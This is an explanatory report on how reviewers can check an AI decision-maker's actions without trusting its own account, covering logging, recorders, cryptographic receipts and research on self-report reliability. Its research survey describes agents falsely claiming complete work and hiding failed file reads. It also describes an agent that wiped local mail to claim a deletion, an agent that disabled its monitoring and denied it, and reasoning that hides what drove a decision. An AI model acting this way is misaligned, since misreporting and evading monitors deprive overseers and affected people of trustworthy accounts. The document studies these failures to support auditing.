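# What a reviewer can verify about an AI decision-maker without relying on its own account

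## What a reviewer has to establish, and from whom

Organisations now let AI systems make decisions that a clerk or an engineer used to make, such as whether to pay a claim or when to change a server's settings. An AI decision-maker is an AI system whose output makes such a decision or triggers an action. Many are agents, which means they call other software (their tools) to fetch documents or send instructions. The provider is the organisation that builds or serves the underlying model. The operator puts the system to work and answers for its use. A reviewer is anyone who checks a decision afterwards, such as an internal auditor, a regulator or a court. Reviewers can usually get the system's own account of a decision more easily than any other.

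Suppose a benefits agency has an AI agent decide 40,000 claims a year. Each claim leaves about 26 log records, as the agent opens the claim form, requests documents from a storage service run by an outside company, looks up the income limit, writes a decision, instructs the payment system, and so on. Nobody reads these records, about 1.04 million a year, unless something goes wrong. The agent refuses one claimant because it concludes that her income is above the limit. She appeals, saying that her payslips show a lower figure. A caseworker asks the agent about this, and it answers that it read the payslips.

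That answer is a self-report, the name for anything a system says about its own inputs, actions or reasons. It may well be true. But a model that never received the files could produce the same sentence, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere, with five questions in hand:

1. Which system ran? The answer covers the exact version of the model, its settings and instructions, and the software around it. The agency or the provider may have changed any of these since the refusal.
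2. What was it given? In this case, the claim form, the payslips and whatever the tools returned, in the form in which they reached the model.
3. What did it decide? The reviewer wants the output itself, and not the letter that some other program drew up from it.
4. What happened as a result? A refusal can stop a payment or open a fraud inquiry, and the payment system may have done something other than what the agent instructed.
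5. Is the record complete? If the agent made 27 calls and the log holds 26, the other four answers may all be wrong.

The claimant holds almost none of this material, and the agency holds only part of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator of a harmful incident would need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Reconstructing the incident also requires the exact version of the system and runtime details such as the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. Developers and deployers often have material that nobody else can see.

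Their test case is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data from the assistant. Public advisories described what happened but omitted information an outsider would need to work out why the assistant complied, including the intermediate prompts and the change log for its defences. A claimant refused by an AI decision-maker is in much the same position as that outsider, but with less technical help.

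### A faithful record of a wrong decision

The five questions don't cover whether the refusal was right. A log could prove that the agent received every payslip, applied the limit in force and refused the claim, even if the agent had wrongly counted a one-off bonus as regular pay or the limit itself was unlawful. Someone who knows benefits law has to judge that on the merits, though the log can help by showing which payslips and which limit the agent used.

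The separation is older than AI agents. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) discusses computers that pick tax returns for audit, score borrowers and run the United States' visa lottery. It describes two problems with publishing the code, which was the usual remedy at the time. If a tax authority publishes its warning signs, cheats can learn to avoid them. Publication also doesn't show the affected person whether the published rule was the one that decided her case.

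"Accountable Algorithms" proposes a way to verify "procedural regularity", which means that an authority fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone. The paper states explicitly that this does not make the rule a good one. For each decision, the authority publishes commitments to the rule, the input and the outcome. A commitment is a published value that fixes some data, which its holder can reveal later but not alter. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed input, produces the committed outcome, and reveals nothing else about the secret data. A court can later order the authority to reveal the committed data.

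Those three commitments correspond to the first three questions above. The fourth question became pressing once AI systems began to act through other people's services. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The paper assesses three measures: identifiers that mark an agent's requests, real-time monitoring, and activity logs.

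Chan and colleagues observe that an agent's deployer can see everything that goes in and out of the agent, while the company behind a tool sees only the calls that reach it but keeps its own records of them. This matters for the benefits case, where the deployer is the agency or a company serving the agent to it, because two parties can hold records of the same event. Chan and colleagues also warn that detailed logs of what an agent does for people can amount to surveillance of those people.

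### Who could falsify each kind of evidence

The self-report is easy to obtain, but anyone involved with the system can influence it. The operator's log may be more reliable, depending on the recorder, the component that writes it, which may be part of the agent's own software. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the party writing such a log is also the party whose activity it describes, so a bug or an attack that corrupts the action can corrupt the entry as well. This is the normal arrangement. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the record.

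Records that another party keeps are harder to tamper with. The storage service has a record of which files it sent to the agency's agent and when, and the bank has a record of whether it paid. Figuera proposes that services also issue a receipt for each call, signed with a key that neither the agent nor the operator holds, so that neither can forge one. However, a service can collude with the operator, and an action that uses no outside service leaves no receipt. Figuera concedes that services have little reason to issue receipts today.

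The remaining two sources are technical. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded. Recomputation means running the same model again on the recorded input, or checking a mathematical proof of the original run.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own narrative can't withstand any. Logs under the provider's control withstand tampering by the agent, but not by anyone else. If the records are signed and an outside witness stores the log's latest fingerprint, the operator and the provider can no longer rewrite them unnoticed, though a record can still be false when it is first entered. Records from attested hardware also protect against false entries by the provider, but no evidence in the scheme withstands a compromise of the hardware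 itself.

The table below applies the same test to the five sources in the agency's case. Each cell shows whether the party supplying the evidence could falsify it without the reviewer noticing.

| Evidence | The AI system | The operator | The provider | The hardware maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Yes | Yes | Yes | By subverting the machine |
| Operator's log | Yes, if it runs or feeds the recorder | Yes; a witness exposes only later edits | The entries it supplies, such as the model's version | By subverting the machine |
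| Another party's record | No, but it can act where that party sees nothing | Only with that party's help | Only with that party's help | By subverting that party's machine |
| Attestation of the software loaded | Only by breaking the chip's protection | Only by breaking the chip's protection | Only by breaking the chip's protection | Yes |
| Recomputation | Only through an input record it wrote | Through the recorded input | Yes, if the rerun needs its servers | By subverting the machine that does the rerun |

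In every row, the reviewer still has to trust somebody. The reviewer can choose records whose writers do not control one another, and keep track of which conclusion rests on which record. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a body of evidence the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion needs. If the bank's signed statement proves that no payment went out, but only the agent's word supports the claim about the payslips, the finding about the payslips is no more reliable than the agent's word. They add that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives the reviewer only "well-attested irrelevance".

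### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Three cryptographic tools turn up in almost every method for protecting or checking such records.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. The fingerprint is the same length for a file of any size, and a sound hash function makes it impractical to find a second file with the same fingerprint. If the storage service hashed each payslip when the claimant uploaded it, the reviewer can hash her own copy and compare the results. A match shows that the two files are identical, but not that the agent opened either of them.

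If the agency publishes the hash of a one-word decision, anyone can discover the decision by hashing "granted" and "refused" and seeing which matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number, the opening key, before hashing. Kroll and colleagues compare the result to a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders cannot read and the owner cannot swap. Suppose the agency publishes a commitment to its decision rules on 1 January. At an appeal in June, it gives the tribunal the rules and the opening key, and the tribunal recomputes the commitment and compares it with the published one. They will differ if anyone edited the rules in March to fit the refusal.

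Kroll and colleagues point out that the envelope does not stop the agency from sealing nonsense or pretending to lose the key. The tribunal would then know that something was wrong but not what. As a partial remedy, courts may presume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed was unfavourable to it.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the claimant's payroll company signs her payslip and somebody then changes the amount from 1,400 to 1,900, the check fails. What a signature protects against depends on who holds the key. If the agency signs its own log, the signature protects against tampering by outsiders, but the agency can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

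### Integrity, completeness and the truth of the input

Integrity means that a record has not changed since it was written. Hashes and signatures are ways to check this, and a vendor who advertises a "tamper-proof log" is seldom promising more. Dai and colleagues showed that a record can pass such a check and still be false. They made an agent's software falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The record was protected by a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

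Completeness means that the recorder captured everything it should have, and that the record still holds all of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot establish this. The proof compares two possible histories of the claimant's case. In one, the agent did exactly what its 26 records describe. In the other, it also looked up a fraud flag from a stranger's file, and the log omits that step. The 26 records, hashes and signatures are the same in both histories. A rule that reads only the log must therefore return the same verdict on both, and if it calls the log complete, it is wrong about the second. The proof assumes that the agent's side writes every record the rule reads. A record from another party can distinguish the two histories if the missing action had to go through that party.

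Zhao and colleagues borrow a distinction from financial auditing. An auditor tests whether recorded events occurred by checking entries in the books against independent sources. To test whether the books are complete, the auditor starts with those sources and looks for matching entries in the books. For the agency, testing completeness means looking in the agent's log for each request on the storage service's list.

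A single entry can also have a gap that goes unnoticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that fingerprints public web addresses. The company had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because the reading might have been partial, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument would read. Each fingerprint was correct for the bytes the instrument had received. A payslip that a tool cut off after the first page would pass the same fingerprint check.

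Neither property establishes that the input is true. The payroll company may have put the wrong salary on a payslip and signed it. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft standard for digital certificates from the web's main standards body, warns that being able to verify a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". To check the salary, the reviewer has to ask the employer or the tax office.

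Zhao and colleagues allow a reviewer to judge a claim supported, contradicted or, if the evidence cannot settle it, undecidable. Some verdicts are harder to reach than others. For example, one authenticated exception is enough to contradict the claim that the agent always reads the payslips before refusing, but supporting that claim requires evidence covering every refusal.

For the single claimant, suppose the agent can get payslips only from the storage service. If the service's log is complete for that day and shows no request, the agent's statement is false. If the log shows that the service delivered the right files before the decision, the reviewer can accept that the agent received them, but not that they affected the refusal. If the service has lost its log for that day, the reviewer cannot settle the question, even if the agent sounds confident.

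## How reliable a system's own account is

The agent in the benefits case told the caseworker only that it had read the payslips. She could also have asked why it refused the claim, and the agency may have kept the reasoning that the agent wrote before it decided. All three are self-reports, but a language model produces each in a different way.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, calculating each from its context, which is all the text available to it. When an agent writes its final report, the context contains its instructions, its earlier messages and whatever the tools returned. The model continues that text with a plausible summary rather than copying out a list of completed actions. If the agent announced that it would read the payslips and the storage service then returned an error, the context contains both, and the agent may report either that it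 read the payslips or that it couldn't.

When an agency uses a model to decide cases, the model generates its explanation of a refusal later, when somebody asks for reasons. It produces reasons that fit the text of the case. The refusal itself was calculated using billions of internal numbers, and the agency has no readable record of them. If a caseworker asks in June about a refusal from March, the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime, and the new version would be explaining another system's decision.

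Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is text the model produces before its answer. It deserves more attention than an explanation because it becomes part of the context and can affect what the model decides. But everything else in the context can affect the decision too, and the model doesn't have to mention it. The reviewer may also receive only a summary of the reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning text in only 670 of 5,851 recorded sessions with coding agents. The median length of that text was 40 characters, the length of "Checking the income limit for this case."

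Each kind of self-report is therefore another output of the system, not an observation of the calculation that produced the decision. Such a report may still be accurate, and researchers have measured how often it is.

### Reports compared with what the agent did

The claim about the payslips is easy to test in a laboratory. The researcher breaks the tool that reads files, asks a question that only the file can answer, and sees whether the agent mentions the problem. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, included this test in a set of 200 tasks, in fields such as medicine and law, that they gave to eleven models, now old. GPT-4.1 did best, but in 27.5% of cases it still answered without mentioning the failure. Kimi-k2 did so in 97.5%. In another group of tasks, the agent could not read the file the user had named, but the same folder contained a file with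 a similar name. In 90% of cases, GLM-4.5 answered from the wrong file without telling the user. A benefits agent that did the same might decide a claim on last year's payslips.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, although their definition requires only that the report make the run look more successful than it was, whether or not that was intended. They also found that strict output formats made the problem more frequent. That should worry an agency whose agent can return only "granted" or "refused", since the agent then has no way to report that it didn't open a file.

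Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used newer models and left the tools working. They asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service that needed a security audit. Each set fitted into the model's context, so an agent could have read every file. The researchers checked the record of tool calls and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models.

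In the 774 incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have completed the review in 409, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count the first two groups as misleading, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within the Claude and GPT families did no better. Requiring an agent to delegate parts of the job to other agents increased the number of files it covered, but when the review was still incomplete, the final report was usually misleading.

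The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all agent work. They built only five scenarios, and they used large sets of files with scattered evidence because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates are a better guide to long, tedious jobs than to short ones.

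Much of the evidence about ordinary use comes from a single collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 6,000 sessions between open-source programmers and coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports from these sessions with the conversation and tool record that preceded each one. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

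Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a similar figure using a different method. Transluce had an AI judge look for "overselling", meaning that a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would get too favourable a picture of the work, although the agent had accurate information available. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

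The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because both come from the same collection. By contrast, the judge found overselling in only 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's internal use of coding agents. The users, tasks and models may all have differed, so the comparison doesn't show why the rates differ. An operator that wants to know the rate for its own agents will have to measure it.

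Many misleading reports describe work that the agent actually did. Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and found that 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent released a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had run and passed, but on the previous version, so a reviewer who only skimmed the log for a successful check could miss the error.

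Some reports have no factual basis. In a session that Transluce rates as severe, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received only empty replies. It then saved a document listing a dozen decisions by the user, who had made none of them. Other agents were supposed to treat that document as settled, and a reviewer reading it later could easily have mistaken it for evidence of what the user had decided.

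Reports also omit most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the typical session contained 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. They also found that the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more the sequence of steps in its report resembled the plan. Agreement between the plan and the report is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed the plan, because the report may repeat the plan instead of describing what the agent did.

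Coding agents seldom correct themselves unless someone complains. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something an agent had done, drawn from 20,574 sessions that include SWE-chat's. Of these episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate reporting. Only 1,504 of all 16,118 episodes were visibly resolved, and the agent corrected itself without a complaint in 3% of those.

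The share of episodes that involved inaccurate reporting rose up to April 2026, even though problems overall became rarer. But the rise was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Their method also misses every false report that the programmer believed.

These studies mostly compare a report with the agent's own tool record, which they assume is genuine. Smyth and colleagues note that some transcripts from the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face were not genuine. Even a genuine record may not settle what happened in somebody else's system. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts and let twenty researchers try to break the agents. One researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email,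 so it wiped its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the mail provider's website and saw the email still there. The study doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, but this case shows why a reviewer should ask whoever runs the affected system.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that its new models more often omitted known obstacles when reporting their work. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October case in which an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring component and then falsely denied it to the user.

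### Explanations that leave out the cause

Nobody can check an explanation against a log, because no log lists the real reasons for a decision. Researchers instead change one detail of the input. If the output changes too, they know the detail mattered and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

The problem predates language models. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining classifiers, feed a classifier many altered copies of a case to estimate which details affect its output. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that used race to score real cases but used a harmless detail to score the altered copies. The tools then identified the harmless detail as the reason for the scores.

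An organisation can choose the explanation that suits it, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). Different explanation methods, and different settings of the same method, can give different reasons for one decision, and there is usually no correct answer to compare them with. An agency that wants its refusal to stand, for example, could pick the reasons that best support it. This is a problem for any reviewer whose interests differ from the operator's, even if every explanation comes from a respectable method.

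A language model's explanations of its own answers can mislead even if nobody designed them to. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for choosing A and almost never mentioned the pattern.

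In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. If a factor was missing from the written reasoning, that was therefore only weak evidence that it had played no part.

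In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. On some tasks the answer followed the mistake, but on others it hardly changed, which suggests that it depended little on the reasoning.

Newer models haven't removed the difficulty. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI's safety overview for that 2026 model, its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The overview also describes GPT-6 Astra as better able to control what it writes there. This finding concerns whether a monitor can catch misconduct by reading the reasoning, which is slightly different from what the hint experiments measured. The consequence for a reviewer is similar, since a chain of thought that shows no misconduct may be weaker evidence of good conduct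 when it comes from a newer model than from its predecessor.

Suppose the agent in the benefits case says it refused the claim because the claimant's income was above the limit. The reviewer can check the income and the limit. To find out whether something else, such as a foreign address, also influenced the decision, she would have to rerun the case with only the address changed.

### What an honest admission is worth

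A system's written reasoning often reveals real faults. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. Transluce's judge also uses reasoning as evidence. If a system writes in its reasoning that a check never ran but tells the user that it passed, a reviewer can catch the false statement by comparing the two. OpenAI still includes chains of thought in its internal monitoring of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

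This is consistent with the hint experiments, because a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning becomes more informative when a task is too hard to do without written intermediate steps. Reading payslips and comparing a total with a limit may well be too easy for this to apply.

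Developers can also train models to admit faults. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a model follow its answer with a separate confession, which listed the instructions it had followed and those it had broken. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault didn't lower the answer's score. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. However, a model can't confess to a mistake it has no way of detecting, and results from one company's tests may not carry over to an agent in a benefits office.

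Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models, which were released after that change, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. The training may have helped with the kind of task it covered, but it didn't make the models' reports reliable when files went unread.

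Some of a model's reports about its internal state are accurate. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it detected anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey could tell which answers were right because he had planted the concept, but a caseworker has no known answer to check a system's account against.

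Suppose the agent leaves at least one payslip unread in 5% of the agency's 40,000 claims a year, which is 2,000 claims. Suppose also that it reports these gaps 19.6% of the time, the rate in Smyth and colleagues' incomplete runs, and never reports a gap that isn't there. It would then report the gap in 392 claims and omit it in 1,608. The caseworker should put the chance of an unread payslip at 5% before she reads a report and at 4.1% after she reads one that mentions no gap, so such a report gives her almost no information. The 392 reported gaps are much more useful because each one identifies a claim that somebody should look at again.

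Suppose that training raises the admission rate to 95%. That leaves 100 bad cases among 38,100 reassuring reports, or about 0.26%, which would be a great improvement for the agency. It helps the reviewer of a single appeal much less, because people whose payslips went unread are more likely to appeal. Many of the 100 cases may therefore reach her, and their reports all contain the same sentence, "I read the payslips."

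Software can help a reviewer tell faithful reports from unfaithful ones if it can read the record as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the tool record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when it was given the same material and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results with a smaller model, which they tested on claims that simple matching rules had failed to settle. It judged 67% of 99 such claims to be supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Anyone who uses an AI judge for this work should first compare its verdicts with a sample checked by hand.

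### Using a self-report in a review

A reviewer should treat an agent's self-report as a lead to check. It can save her a lot of time, because it lists files, dates and steps that she can look up. For each factual claim, she should look for a record that the agent didn't write, such as the storage service's log in the case of the payslips. She should also check the claims in the summary that an agent writes when it asks a person to approve an action.

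The reviewer should record a mismatch between the agent's report and the log as a finding, even if the refusal turns out to be correct. Suppose the agent reports that it looked up a fraud flag, but the log shows no such step. Either the agent reported a step it didn't take, in which case its reports on other claims need checking too, or the log is missing an entry. A missing entry may be more serious for the agency, because the same gap could affect every other case in the log.

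## What to record and where to record it

A log may omit the lookup of a fraud flag because the recorder was in the wrong place to capture it. The agency can put a recorder inside the agent, in the software that runs the agent, at a gateway between the agent and other systems, or with an independent party. The systems that receive the agent's calls can also keep their own records.

### Places for the recorder

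The simplest arrangement is to have the agent keep its own log, for example by giving it a tool that adds a line to a file. This takes almost no effort, and the agent can note why it chose a step. But the log is still a self-report, so it is no more reliable than the agent's summary. Anyone who can influence the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an uploaded document, can also influence the log.

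Every agent also depends on ordinary software that assembles the context, sends it to the model and carries out the tool calls the model requests. This software is the best place on the agency's side to capture the full input, because a recorder there can copy the text as it passes through. Commercial monitoring products such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect records from inside the agent's process. Figuera considers such records essential for debugging because they include the prompts and the written reasoning.

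This recorder doesn't capture what the provider does on its own servers, such as adding instructions or switching to another version of the model. It also misses some of what is done by programs the agent starts. If the agent runs a script that makes its own network connections, the log holds the command and whatever the script printed, but not the connections. The operator can alter the log, and so can the agent if it has write access to where the log is stored. The log will also contain claimants' payslips, which the agency then has to protect.

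A gateway is a separate program that the agent's calls pass through on their way to other systems. It receives each request and reply, and it can hold a request until it has written a log entry. An agent without access to the gateway's machine can't edit that entry. The gateway doesn't record calls that go around it, so the network has to block every other route. It also doesn't record files that the agent reads on its own machine, or the model's input unless calls to the model go through it too. Every call takes slightly longer, and the agent can't work while the gateway is down.

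Several products sign agents' records at this point. Figuera describes Pipelock, which signs in a companion process; AgentROA, which signs at the network's exit; and Attested Intelligence, which signs in a program that relays tool calls. The operator controls the signing machine in all three cases, so the signature protects the record from tampering by the agent but not by the operator.

The system that receives an agent's request can record what arrived and what it did in response. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for services to record each request as they received it, rather than as the agent reports it. A storage service's log can therefore show a reviewer which files the service sent, but not why the agent requested them or what it decided. Whoever runs a service can also alter its log. If the agency runs the payment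 system itself, that system's log is no more independent of the agency than the agent's log is, and the reviewer should ask the bank for its records.

The main difficulty in using these logs is matching their entries to the agent's. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the September version of the same proposal, describes a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three agents handled the request, one each for the traveller, the booking agency and the airline. Without linked records, the traveller can't find out which of them made the mistake. The proposal is to send a shared identifier with each request, so that somebody can later join the different parties' records.

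An independent party can run the recorder or only store what the recorder writes. If an outside company ran the gateway, the agency couldn't alter the record without the company's help. A version of Pipelock with an outside signer was planned but had not been released when Figuera wrote. Outside storage is easier to arrange. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, recommends keeping one copy that the operator can search and another that accepts new entries but no changes. A compliance team or an outside auditor would run the second copy, and the two would be compared hourly or daily. The comparison would expose only edits made after the entries were recorded. An outside auditor is the better choice for an appeal, since the compliance team works for the agency. The agency would have to pay the auditor and either disclose personal data to it or send only hashes.

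The benefits agency could reasonably combine a recorder in the agent's software to log the model's input, a gateway to log the calls, and an outside party to store hashes of both logs. The agency should also agree with the storage service and the bank on how long they keep their own records.

### What to keep for each decision

| What to keep | Why the reviewer needs it | Best source |
|---|---|---|
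| The full input to every model call, including standing instructions and retrieved documents | To see what the system was given, in the form in which it reached the model | The software that runs the agent |
| The versions of the model and of the software around it | To identify the system that ran | The provider for the model, the operator for the rest |
| Sampling settings and seed | To repeat the run | The software that runs the agent, or the provider |
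| Every tool call and the result it returned | To find failed or partial reads | The gateway and the receiving system |
| The model's unedited output | To see the decision before another program turned it into a letter | The software that runs the agent |
| The permission relied on | To check that the agent was allowed to act | The system that granted the permission |
| Human approvals | To see who approved which action, and when | The system that collected the approval |
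| The outcome | To see what actually happened | The receiving system |
| The time and serial number of every step | To put the steps in order and notice gaps | Each recorder, checked against an outside clock |

Standing instructions are the text the operator places before every case, such as a rule for counting bonuses. The agency may edit them between a refusal in March and an appeal in June, so it has to keep the old text. It also has to keep a copy of anything the agent looked up. If the record holds only a link to the table of income limits and the agency raises the limit in April, the reviewer will see the wrong figure.

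A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and the sampling settings control how random the choice is. If the agency hasn't recorded those settings and the random seed, and a rerun grants a claim that the original run denied, the difference may be due only to chance.

If a log recorded tool calls without their results, a reviewer would see a request for the payslips followed by a refusal, which looks normal, and couldn't tell whether the request returned three payslips or an error. The reviewer also needs to know which permissions were in force when the agent acted, because they can change during a case, for example when a caseworker grants extra authority or an access right expires.

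Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. Sharif estimates that a detailed record containing hashes instead of content takes 800 to 2,000 bytes, so the agency's 1.04 million records would take about 0.8 to 2.1 gigabytes a year. Storing the full content of 40,000 claims would add 80 gigabytes if each claim came to 2 megabytes, which is still cheap. Protecting that many people's financial records would be a more serious burden than storing them.

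### Recording before the action

Suppose the agent instructs the payment system to stop a claimant's benefit, then crashes. If the recorder writes only after each action, the log ends at the previous step and doesn't show the stopped payment. If it writes an entry before each action, the reviewer finds an intended action with no recorded outcome and knows to check the payment system.

Records written before an action help in the same way when the payment system acts but its reply gets lost. The agent may then repeat the instruction, and the log will show both attempts. Early records also help when an action disables the recorder, as could have happened with the OpenAI agent that removed a monitoring component. The entry would survive if the recorder had already sent it to another machine.

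Sharif points out that a record written after an action can't prove that a policy check came before it. The March version of Sharif's format had no rule about this, and people who had built software on it reported the gap. The August version requires an early record whenever a check denies an agent's decision or passes it to a human. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires one before the agent changes another system, moves money or delegates work. A second record then gives the result.

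The format relies on the recorder to state truthfully when it wrote each entry, and that statement is weak evidence. In Sharif's own example, an agent checks a £500 payment against a sanctions list, and the entry for that check is labelled as written before the action. The same entry gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which no recorder could have known in advance. The tests Sharif specifies for log-validation software would not catch the contradiction.

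A recorder can provide better evidence by sending a hash of each entry to an outside timestamping service before allowing the action. The reviewer can compare the timestamp with the time in the receiving system's log. Sharif puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, or 1.3 to 5.2 seconds for a claim with 26 records if the recorder sends the hashes one by one. The agency could limit timestamping to the few steps that affect a payment.

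In Sharif's format, "success" in an early record means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so a reviewer who searches the log for successful payments could count payments that never went out.

### Receipts from the receiving system

Figuera's signed receipts would give the reviewer something stronger than an extract from the storage service's log. The protocol is called Sello, and in the payslips case it would work like this:

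1. The agency creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The issuer of the agent's access token, a signed digital pass, puts the public key into the token.
2. The agent presents the token to the storage service and asks for the payslips. The service checks the issuer's signature, which would fail if anyone had replaced the agency's key.
3. The service sends the files or refuses the request.
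4. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result ("success", "error" or "denied"), and hashes of the request and the reply.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the agency's public key and signs it with its own secret key.
6. It submits the receipt to a public log, which returns a proof that it has added the receipt.
7. During a review, the agency uses the token to find the receipts in the log. It checks the log's proof and the service's signature, and decrypts the contents.

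If the service had returned an error, the receipt would record it, and the agent couldn't change the receipt without the service's key. If the service had sent files, the reviewer would need the service's exact reply to compare with the hash. The claimant's own scan of the same payslip would produce a different hash even if every figure was identical.

Figuera's laptop created each 467-byte receipt in about 0.45 milliseconds. Even if all 1.04 million of the agency's records had receipts, a year's receipts would take up about 486 megabytes, and the laptop could check them in under six minutes. These figures leave out the time needed to send receipts to a real public log, but a service could send them after answering the agent.

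Getting services to issue receipts is the harder problem, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A reviewer can draw a conclusion from a missing receipt only if they know that the service issues one for every call. If the storage service issued receipts and the bank did not, the reviewer could check the agent's reads but not its payments. The public log could also return only some of the receipts, and those would still pass every check.

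A service could collude with the agency and sign a false receipt. To guard against this, Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services, since a fabricated action is unlikely to have left traces at all of them. That could work for a payment that passes through two banks, but it helps much less with the payslips, because only the storage service is involved in sending them.

Figuera designed Sello for an agent's owner who doesn't trust the company running the agent, and only the owner can decrypt the receipts. In the benefits case the owner is the agency, so the claimant or the tribunal would need the agency's cooperation to read them. If the agency lost its private key, nobody could read them. Figuera suggests also encrypting each receipt for a regulator, but has not built this.

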